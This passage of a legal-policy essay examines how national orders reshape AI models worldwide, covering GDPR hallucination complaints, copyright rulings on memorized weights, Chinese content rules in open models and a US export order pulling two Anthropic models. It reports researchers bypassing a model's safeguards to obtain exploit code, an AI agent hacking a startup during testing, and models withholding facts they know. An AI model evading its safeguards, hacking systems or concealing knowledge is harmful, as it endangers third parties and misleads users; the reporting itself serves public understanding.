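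Complaints to data protection authorities also raise the question of whether a provider must correct what its model generates about someone. Under the GDPR, companies must keep personal data accurate. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by also hiding other information about them.

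In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, and had included true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

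OpenAI could have limited a name filter to Norway. Web search, a general ChatGPT feature not limited to Norwegian users, had already corrected the answer without any order. Holmen's complaint would matter most for someone whose name brings up no useful web pages, or for users who turn search off.

### Blocks on access and changes to the product

National authorities have blocked access to a chatbot, or to some of its posts, more often than they have ordered its provider to change it worldwide. The table compares their demands with those in Amsterdam and Hamburg.

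| Authority | Demand | Reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection authority, March 2023 | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | People in Italy | OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks, then changed its notices and privacy controls |
| Ankara court, July 2025 | Block Grok posts insulting President Erdoğan and others | Turkey | A local block on the posts, not on Grok as a whole |
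| Hamburg court, September 2025 | Stop repeating a false claim about Campact | Apparently no stated territory | Technical changes unclear |
| Indonesian government, January 2026 | Cut off Grok | Indonesia | Access returned in February after X described new safeguards |
| Malaysian regulator, January 2026 | Cut off Grok | Malaysia | Access returned within two weeks after X added safeguards |
| European Commission, January 2026 | Investigation into whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | EU | No outcome by early December |
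| Amsterdam court, March 2026 | Stop undressing residents and producing child abuse imagery | Residents' images anywhere; child abuse imagery mainly in the Netherlands | Companies said safeguards were already global |
| Data protection authorities asked by noyb, 2024 and 2025 | Correct or delete invented facts | The person's data, wherever users ask | OpenAI said in the first case that it could block the data but not correct it |

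The Italian order covered the data of people in Italy, so it arguably applied even when a user in Canada asked ChatGPT about somebody in Milan. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, so the Canadian could still ask. As in the Dutch case, the order was defined by whose data the company used, but OpenAI geoblocked by the user's location.

To get ChatGPT back into Italy, OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also added a setting for users everywhere to turn off their chat history. It let people request deletion of inaccurate information but told the Italian authority that it could not yet correct the errors. The order therefore contributed to some changes outside Italy, but these were changes to notices and controls, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the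 model.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. X announced its restriction on editing photographs of real people on 14 January. The timing suggests the blocks put pressure on the company, but they can't be the full explanation. xAI had already limited image generation to paying users, Britain's regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, and American officials were also looking into Grok.

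The companies take the loss of a market seriously. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI and X, warned in a regulatory filing that inquiries into such images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this meant SpaceX as a whole or only xAI.

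Turkey's order seems only to have hidden particular posts in Turkey. xAI did change Grok's instructions in the same week of July 2025, but it did so after an outcry over posts in which Grok had praised Hitler, and no court had ordered the change.

Of the measures in the table, the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia seem most likely to have contributed to a worldwide change in what a system would generate, even though each applied in only one country. xAI decided how much of its new restriction to apply worldwide. The Amsterdam order has a much wider stated reach, but it came after xAI's global safeguards, and no public evidence shows what the company changed because of it. None of these measures is known to have made xAI or OpenAI retrain a model.

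The European Commission could still require more. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in those reports, whether as part of X or as a related system. The Commission's investigation had produced no decision after more than ten months, while the Amsterdam court ruled a month after the summons.

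An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December 2026. It applies to systems on the European market, so xAI can comply by removing the function there, without having to know where the person in a photograph lives. If xAI still let someone in Brazil use Grok to undress a resident of Utrecht in a photograph, it would break the Dutch order but not the EU ban.

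## Orders that reach the model's weights

xAI can obey the EU's ban on undressing tools by switching off one function for users in Europe. It would have no such option if a court ordered it to delete or retrain the model itself. The weights are a single file, and a provider usually runs copies of that file in every data center that serves its users. If it deletes or retrains the model, it does so for every country.

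Most disputes about weights so far have been about copyright, which gives authors control over copies of their work. What a court can order in these cases depends partly on whether a trained model counts as a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, an English court and a German court gave opposite answers within a week of each other.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI's Irish and American companies over nine well-known song lyrics. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as "What are the lyrics of 'Atemlos'?", without web search. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of several lyrics and at least four lines of each of the others, sometimes mixed with invented lines. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data.

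OpenAI denied that its model contained the song lyrics. It argued that nobody could point to a set of numbers that held a particular song, because the weights only reflect relationships between words across all the training data. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) disagreed in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). It found that the model must have memorized the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for it to have produced by chance and GEMA's questions had not supplied the words. EU law covers copies in any form. An MP3 file counts as a copy even though it discards part of a recording, and the judges saw no reason to treat a model differently because it stores text as probabilities.

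OpenAI tried to show that a user can make a chatbot produce almost anything. It wrote a puzzle of 13 questions whose answers, put together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the puzzle mainly showed how little GEMA's lawyers had needed to do to get lyrics from the chatbot.

OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The judges held that the exception covers copies a company makes while assembling its training data, but not copies that stay in the finished model, because those are not used for further analysis.

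The order of 11 November 2025 forbids both companies to reproduce the lyrics in their models or in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI had warned that it might have to close its service in Germany, and asked for at least six months to adapt. LG München I replied that OpenAI could buy a license. OpenAI had also known about the complaint for more than a year and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. The judges therefore expected that obeying might mean retraining, but when explaining why they refused the delay, they did not mention what retraining would change for users outside Germany.

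They may have seen no need to, since they applied German copyright law, which protects the lyrics only in Germany. OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany. The ban on copies in the model doesn't specify a territory, but Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes it as a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. If that is right, OpenAI could serve users in Germany from servers in another country without changing the weights.

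OpenAI would still have to comply with the ban on answers that contain the lyrics. The court held that OpenAI makes the lyrics available to the public as soon as users can retrieve them, whether or not anyone does, so a filter for users in Germany would have to be very reliable at blocking them.

Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The lower court declined to send it to the CJEU, but the appeal judges could. If the CJEU agreed that memorized text is a copy, moving the servers to Ireland would help much less, because the same EU definition applies there.

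### Photographs in London

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped most of its case. It dropped the claim that training had infringed its copyright because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about the generated images once Stability had filtered out the prompts that produced them.

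Getty was left relying on a rule against importing or dealing in infringing copies made abroad. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that the argument depended on whether making the weights would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had made them in the United Kingdom. Getty said it would have, because training had involved copying its photographs.

On 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that the model's weights were an infringing copy. She agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file. She also found that offering the weights for download to people in the United Kingdom, who then downloaded them, amounted to importing them, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she held that a copy must have contained the work at some point, and these weights never had. She called them "purely the product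 of the patterns and features" that the model had learned (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

The two rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA showed that the model reproduced particular lyrics, while Getty's central argument was about copying during training. An English judge who saw a model return a particular photograph in response to a simple request might decide that the weights did store it. But the courts also disagree in principle. OpenAI lost in Munich even though it described its weights much as Smith described Stability's.

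Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending. If Getty wins, every download of such a model into the United Kingdom could count as importing an infringing copy. An English court could then stop Stability from supplying people there, but it would have no obvious reason under a rule about imports to order Stability to delete weights stored in America.

### A German ban on training in the United States

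The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA had brought against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of recordings, and had taken the disputed songs from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloading. The court forbade Suno to store six pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", in a model in Germany (LG München I, 2026). It also forbade Suno to copy them in the United States to train a music model.

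Suno could avoid the first ban by moving its model off the German servers that deliver songs quickly to users there. The second ban is harder to avoid. If Suno obeys it, no model it later trains in America will have learned from those recordings. The order names two countries, but it could therefore change the weights of future models for users everywhere, including Brazil. The order does not require Suno to delete the models it already has.

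The court based its jurisdiction over training in America on a German statute that lets a collecting society such as GEMA bring all its claims against one infringer before one court. Legislators had in mind promoters who moved from town to town, but the judges saw nothing in the wording that limited the statute to Germany. They argued that international law confines a state to its own territory only when it enforces its decisions, and that otherwise a genuine link is enough. They found that link in the protective principle, which lets a state act against threats to its important interests.

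That stretches the principle, which states normally invoke over things like espionage or forged currency. The court had a better fallback argument, which was that GEMA is based in Germany, most of the songwriters it represented are German, and what Suno did in America was closely connected to what it offered in Germany.

Both sides accepted that American law governed the training, so the court was not applying German copyright rules abroad. But Suno relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and the ban means this defense failed. American courts are divided on whether fair use covers AI training. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts a ruling that Anthropic could train on lawfully obtained books with one that rejected fair use for an AI company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal materials. An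 American judge might not welcome a Munich court's decision on the question. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce the training ban in Germany if it posts €150,000 as security, and Suno can decide whether keeping its German customers is worth complying.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

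Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. From 2018 it asked users in the EU and three American states before applying face recognition to their photos, but turned it on by default for everyone else. It used some of the photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' facial data. Although the company had treated users differently by location, deleting the models made them unavailable to customers in every country.

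These orders raised little concern about comity, because the American agency plainly had power over the companies involved. They also concerned fairly specialized systems. No American order seems to have forced a company to destroy a large language model. *The New York Times* asked for such an order in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. When Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated book files but kept its models.

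Checking that a company has deleted a model is difficult. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which means it could be punished for lying, but a sworn statement would not reveal a backup the company had forgotten. A company may also have trained a second model on the first one's answers, or adapted a copy and renamed it. The order covers those models only if the regulator defined the material to be deleted broadly enough.

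Retraining is harder still to verify. LG München I described two ways to detect memorized text. If the training text is known, a tester can compare it with the model's answers to simple questions. Otherwise, the tester can measure the probability the model assigns to each word it produces, which is unusually high for memorized text. Either method can show that a lyric is still in the model but can't prove that it has been removed, because a filter may be hiding it and a cleverer prompt often brings back text that seemed to be gone. A court could appoint an expert to examine the weights directly, if the provider can be made to give access to its most valuable file.

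The woman in A could borrow GEMA's method and test the chatbot with web search turned off. If it still repeats the bribery allegation, the weights are probably part of the cause. But GEMA could compare the answers with a fixed text, and she may not have one. The model may have invented the allegation by combining unrelated facts, as ChatGPT apparently did with Arve Hjalmar Holmen. In that case, there is no document to remove from the training data, and the provider would have to train the model not to make the claim, which might still reappear.

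### What the EU can do through its market

*Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) describes a loophole in copyright law. A developer can train a model where copying is legal, then sell it where the same training would have been an infringement. Getty's dropped claim is an example. The EU has tried to close this loophole by setting conditions for models sold in its market, so that it does not have to prove that a model is a copy.

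Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and professional users of an AI system if the system's output is used in the EU. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a European company that hires a contractor abroad to help it recruit staff. If the contractor uses an AI system for this, the system has to comply. The rule stops companies from avoiding the Act by running their software elsewhere, but Hermanns and colleagues point out that a developer has to guess in advance where people will use the results.

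The rule about outputs applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. For the underlying general-purpose model, the provider's duties begin when it puts the model on the EU market, for example through an API or as a download. Someone in Toronto emailing one of the model's answers to Paris does not alone trigger those duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting authors' opt-outs from data mining. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. Kochetkov calls the summary duty procedural because it serves regulators more than authors who want to know whether a company used their work.

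In 2026, the European Parliament asked for a stronger rule that would allow generative AI on the EU market only if it complies with EU copyright law, regardless of where the developer trained it. This is a request and not yet a law, since only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation. If it became law, the EU could keep a developer out of its market over copying that was legal where it happened.

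Rättzén worries that other countries would follow and leave developers facing conflicting laws about the same training run. "Conflicting" is a little strong, because a developer can usually satisfy every copyright law by leaving the disputed works out. But training happens once for all markets, so the strictest law would determine what the model learns, the Brussels effect at its strongest, unless the developer paid for a second training run.

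Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can already ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, and as of early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used them to restrict or recall a model. Such powers are still rare. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven.

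A withdrawal under the Act concerns the EU market. OpenAI or Google could comply by cutting off European customers, without affecting Americans. The weights would change for everyone only if the provider chose to fix its single model and return to Europe. A recall requires that the company be able to get the product back or disable it, which a provider can do with a hosted model because it never handed over the weights.

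### Chinese content rules in downloaded models

China's rules have reached users abroad without any order to a foreign company. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content such as incitement to undermine state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that it ought to refuse and at most 5 percent of those that it ought to answer.

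These rules do not apply to a service offered only abroad. A Chinese developer could comply by filtering its domestic service, and some do use filters. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched answers appear and then vanish. But developers also train their models to refuse or to give the official line, and when they publish the weights, everyone who downloads them gets a model with that training.

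How often such models refuse depends heavily on the questions. In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's R1 on 1,360 prompts it had chosen to provoke refusals on topics sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85 percent. In a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu used 145 questions about Chinese politics and found that DeepSeek refused about 36 percent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused under 3 percent.

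The effect also goes beyond refusals. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The Center had downloaded DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers, so a filter in China could not have caused the difference. The Center is part of a government that competes with China, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

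Further training can remove much of this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts in several languages to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity reported that the model answered them and reasoned as well as before. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined a smaller model from the same project. It answered freely, but some of the refusals came back in a version compressed to use less memory.

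Training a model to answer censored questions truthfully may not require examples about China. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models often gave false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training them on general examples of honesty made them more truthful about the censored subjects too, so they had evidently learned the facts and then learned to withhold them.

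Restrictions can also spread when one model is trained on another's answers. The smaller DeepSeek model that Rager and colleagues studied started as Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained it further on R1's answers, which passed on R1's avoidance of forbidden topics along with its reasoning. A person in the United States could therefore download a model based on an American one and get answers shaped by Chinese rules.

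Most people will never retrain a model, so what the developer built in matters a great deal. But people who know how to retrain one can undo the developer's work, and they could also undo a court-ordered change, such as training that removed the allegation against the woman in A.

### Why nobody can recall the copies

A court that acts after the weights are released can do less, because the provider cannot make anyone replace their copy. Copies can run offline, and the provider has no list of who holds them.

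Even taking down a model's download page may do little to limit access to it. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other users soon uploaded copies, and the model remained easy to find.

A court could issue orders against the websites that host the copies. Many people download models from Hugging Face, an American company, and an order against it would make a banned model harder to get in every country, much as Verisign's removal of one address closed a site worldwide. The order would not affect copies on file-sharing networks or private hard drives.

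The Munich and London rulings have different consequences for people who store a model's weights. If memorized lyrics are copies, as the Munich court held, then anyone in Germany who stores an open-weight model containing them may be infringing copyright, and GEMA could pursue a university or company that runs one. Under Smith's reasoning, people who hold Stable Diffusion's weights in Britain have no infringing copy of Getty's photographs to give up. Even under the Munich ruling, GEMA would have to find the holders first, and it would have no claim under German law against someone who keeps the file in Canada.

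## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could withdraw both models from everyone at once, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do.

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Their shared underlying model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, helped look for weaknesses. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to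 foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, which News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and his department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

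The words "wherever located" extended the order to foreigners inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations do not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign. In principle, a German engineer with a green card could keep using the models while a German colleague on a temporary visa could not.

Since Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

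### The dispute over the bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the fullest public account of the government's position, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's response.

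In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. That fits Sacks's account, since a bypass matters more if a hostile service can exploit it. But Lutnick did not say which military uses the department had in mind.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its statement on the day of the order, it wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. The company also argued that no provider can prevent every bypass, so withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked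 Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not extracted anything uniquely dangerous. It doesn't rule out that the same technique could unlock more, and officials had reason to worry about the capabilities the safeguards were blocking. Anthropic's first statement also made the finding sound milder than its later one did, because it mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. The government had a reasonable case for demanding a fix, but a weaker one for cutting off every foreigner from Fable 5 while models that could do the same things stayed on sale.

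Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restrictions. None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but he left room for the suspicion by explaining so little.

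It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass. Neither of its two statements mentions a request to fix it. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about this on 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

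### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of "trusted partners". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

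Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. This makes sense for an export control, because the department knew who would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for current and future releases, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted him as saying of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked."

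### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

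Companies call such a notice an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent them fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. It doesn't publish them. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in every country. The regulation gives an obvious reason to restrict a Chinese intelligence service but not a hospital in Toronto. The department could reply that spies can open accounts from anywhere under false names, but that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product a spy might want.

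Both grounds also require an export. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, their prompt goes to a server, which sends back an answer. The weights stay on the server, and the user never sees them.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export, and so is outside its control, if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access but has not become law. The vote suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power that Lutnick used five months later, though legislators sometimes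 pass a bill only to remove doubt.

The department has at least two possible answers. One relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like handing over the technology. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make every use of a chatbot an export.

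The other answer treats the model's outputs as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but the argument would justify controlling only dangerous outputs. To ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate those outputs from harmless ones, the point the two sides disputed.

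The legal argument is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But strict controls on those employees could have prevented some of the people best able to fix the bypass from working on it. The argument is much weaker for ordinary users abroad, who were most of the people the order covered.

### The Legion lawsuit

A court could have settled this after Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order.

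Legion argued that Lutnick had gone beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some government controls. Legion dropped the case once international access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether the order was lawful.

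Anthropic was not a party to the case. It was evidently willing to go to court, since it was already suing the government over the blacklist, but negotiation restored both models within three weeks. A final judgment would probably have taken much longer. The same thing could happen again, because a short shutdown is likely to end before a court can rule on it, and the next customer to sue would have to start over.

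### From a rule about users to a change in answers

Lutnick restricted who could use the models but set no rule about what they could write. When Fable 5 came back, though, its behavior had changed for all users.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. In return, Anthropic accepted that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, because a programmer checking a program for flaws may ask much the same question as an attacker looking for a way in. This affects programmers both inside and outside the United States. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that some users also complained of worse performance after the model returned, but their complaints don't show that the classifier was the cause.

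The order was probably not the only cause of the change. Anthropic updates its classifiers regularly and might have blocked the technique anyway. But it regarded the behavior in the Amazon report as routine defensive work, so without the order it would have had less reason to accept the extra false alarms.

Anthropic had little reason to apply the new classifier only to foreigners, because it would have needed to check every user's nationality, and a foreign spy could still have used an American's account. The result resembles the Brussels effect.

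Foreign users have less to complain about here than readers in B would if a court in A suppressed the bribery allegation. A filter against hacking protects people in many countries, since attackers can exploit the same software flaw anywhere. But governments might disagree about how to balance security and convenience, and only the American government took part in setting that balance. Officials in Brazil, for example, had no say in how many harmless requests from Brazilian programmers the classifier would block.

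### The home state's advantage

The US government did not need a foreign court to recognize its order, unlike the woman in A. Anthropic's headquarters and much of its staff are in the United States, where officials could bring criminal charges. Anthropic could not escape the order by leaving the market, as a provider can with many foreign orders.

A company's home state also avoids much of the argument about comity. The United States was restricting what an American company could supply from home, and states are ordinarily free to restrict their own exports. That makes little difference to people abroad, who in this case lost far more than access to one allegation, since they could not use the public model at all for 18 days.

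The US government could also act without a hearing. In Amsterdam, xAI and the X companies argued their case before the judge ruled, and the court published its reasons. Lutnick's letter was confidential and took effect immediately. It became public only because journalists obtained it and Anthropic announced the order.

 

Anthropic could apply for a license and negotiate, but its customers, American or foreign, had no part in either. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so is not a neutral observer, points out that the withdrawal letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

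The settlement may have more lasting effects than the shutdown. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. American officials can therefore ask for changes before anyone abroad has used a model, and foreign users would have no way of knowing what the officials had asked for.

### Reactions abroad

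The shutdown also affected close American allies. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey in England, conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the country that makes them can withdraw within days, even from its allies. They doubt that most countries could solve this by training their own, because the cost of the leading models keeps rising and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power. They suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access, share resources with their neighbors and keep open-weight models in reserve.

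An open-weight model would have remained available after an order like Lutnick's, but it may be less capable. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them to avoid American export controls may get models shaped by Chinese content rules.

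### The executive order and later controls

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could provide this access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process.

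The executive order states that nothing in its section on these models authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement. Lutnick still imposed one on two models. That conflicts with the spirit of the order but probably not with its wording, because he relied on other laws and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Developers now know that the government can use those laws if they decline to cooperate voluntarily.

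On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had asked for the limit, which OpenAI described as short-term. Users elsewhere had to wait, even though nobody had announced an export control on the model.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing. Lieu had signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's legal basis. These positions are compatible, since a legislator can want the government to have a shutdown power and still want Congress to define it.

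In November, the Commerce Department addressed remote access again, this time to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to get a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The department published this rule, invited comments and tied the restriction to hardware shipped abroad. The department also formally rescinded a 2025 rule that would have controlled the export of model weights but was never enforced. The new rule therefore does not settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

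There is no public sign that the department has sent another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Such letters are normally confidential, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't sent one. A provider that received one before launching a model could delay the release or add a classifier without telling users why.

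## Tests for when an order should apply worldwide

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained very little about why his June letter to Anthropic had to cover every foreigner in the world. Legal scholars and policy groups have proposed tests that would make a judge or official justify giving an order worldwide reach. They wrote these tests with search engines and social networks in mind, so the tests need some adapting for chatbots.

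### Proposals that start from a local order

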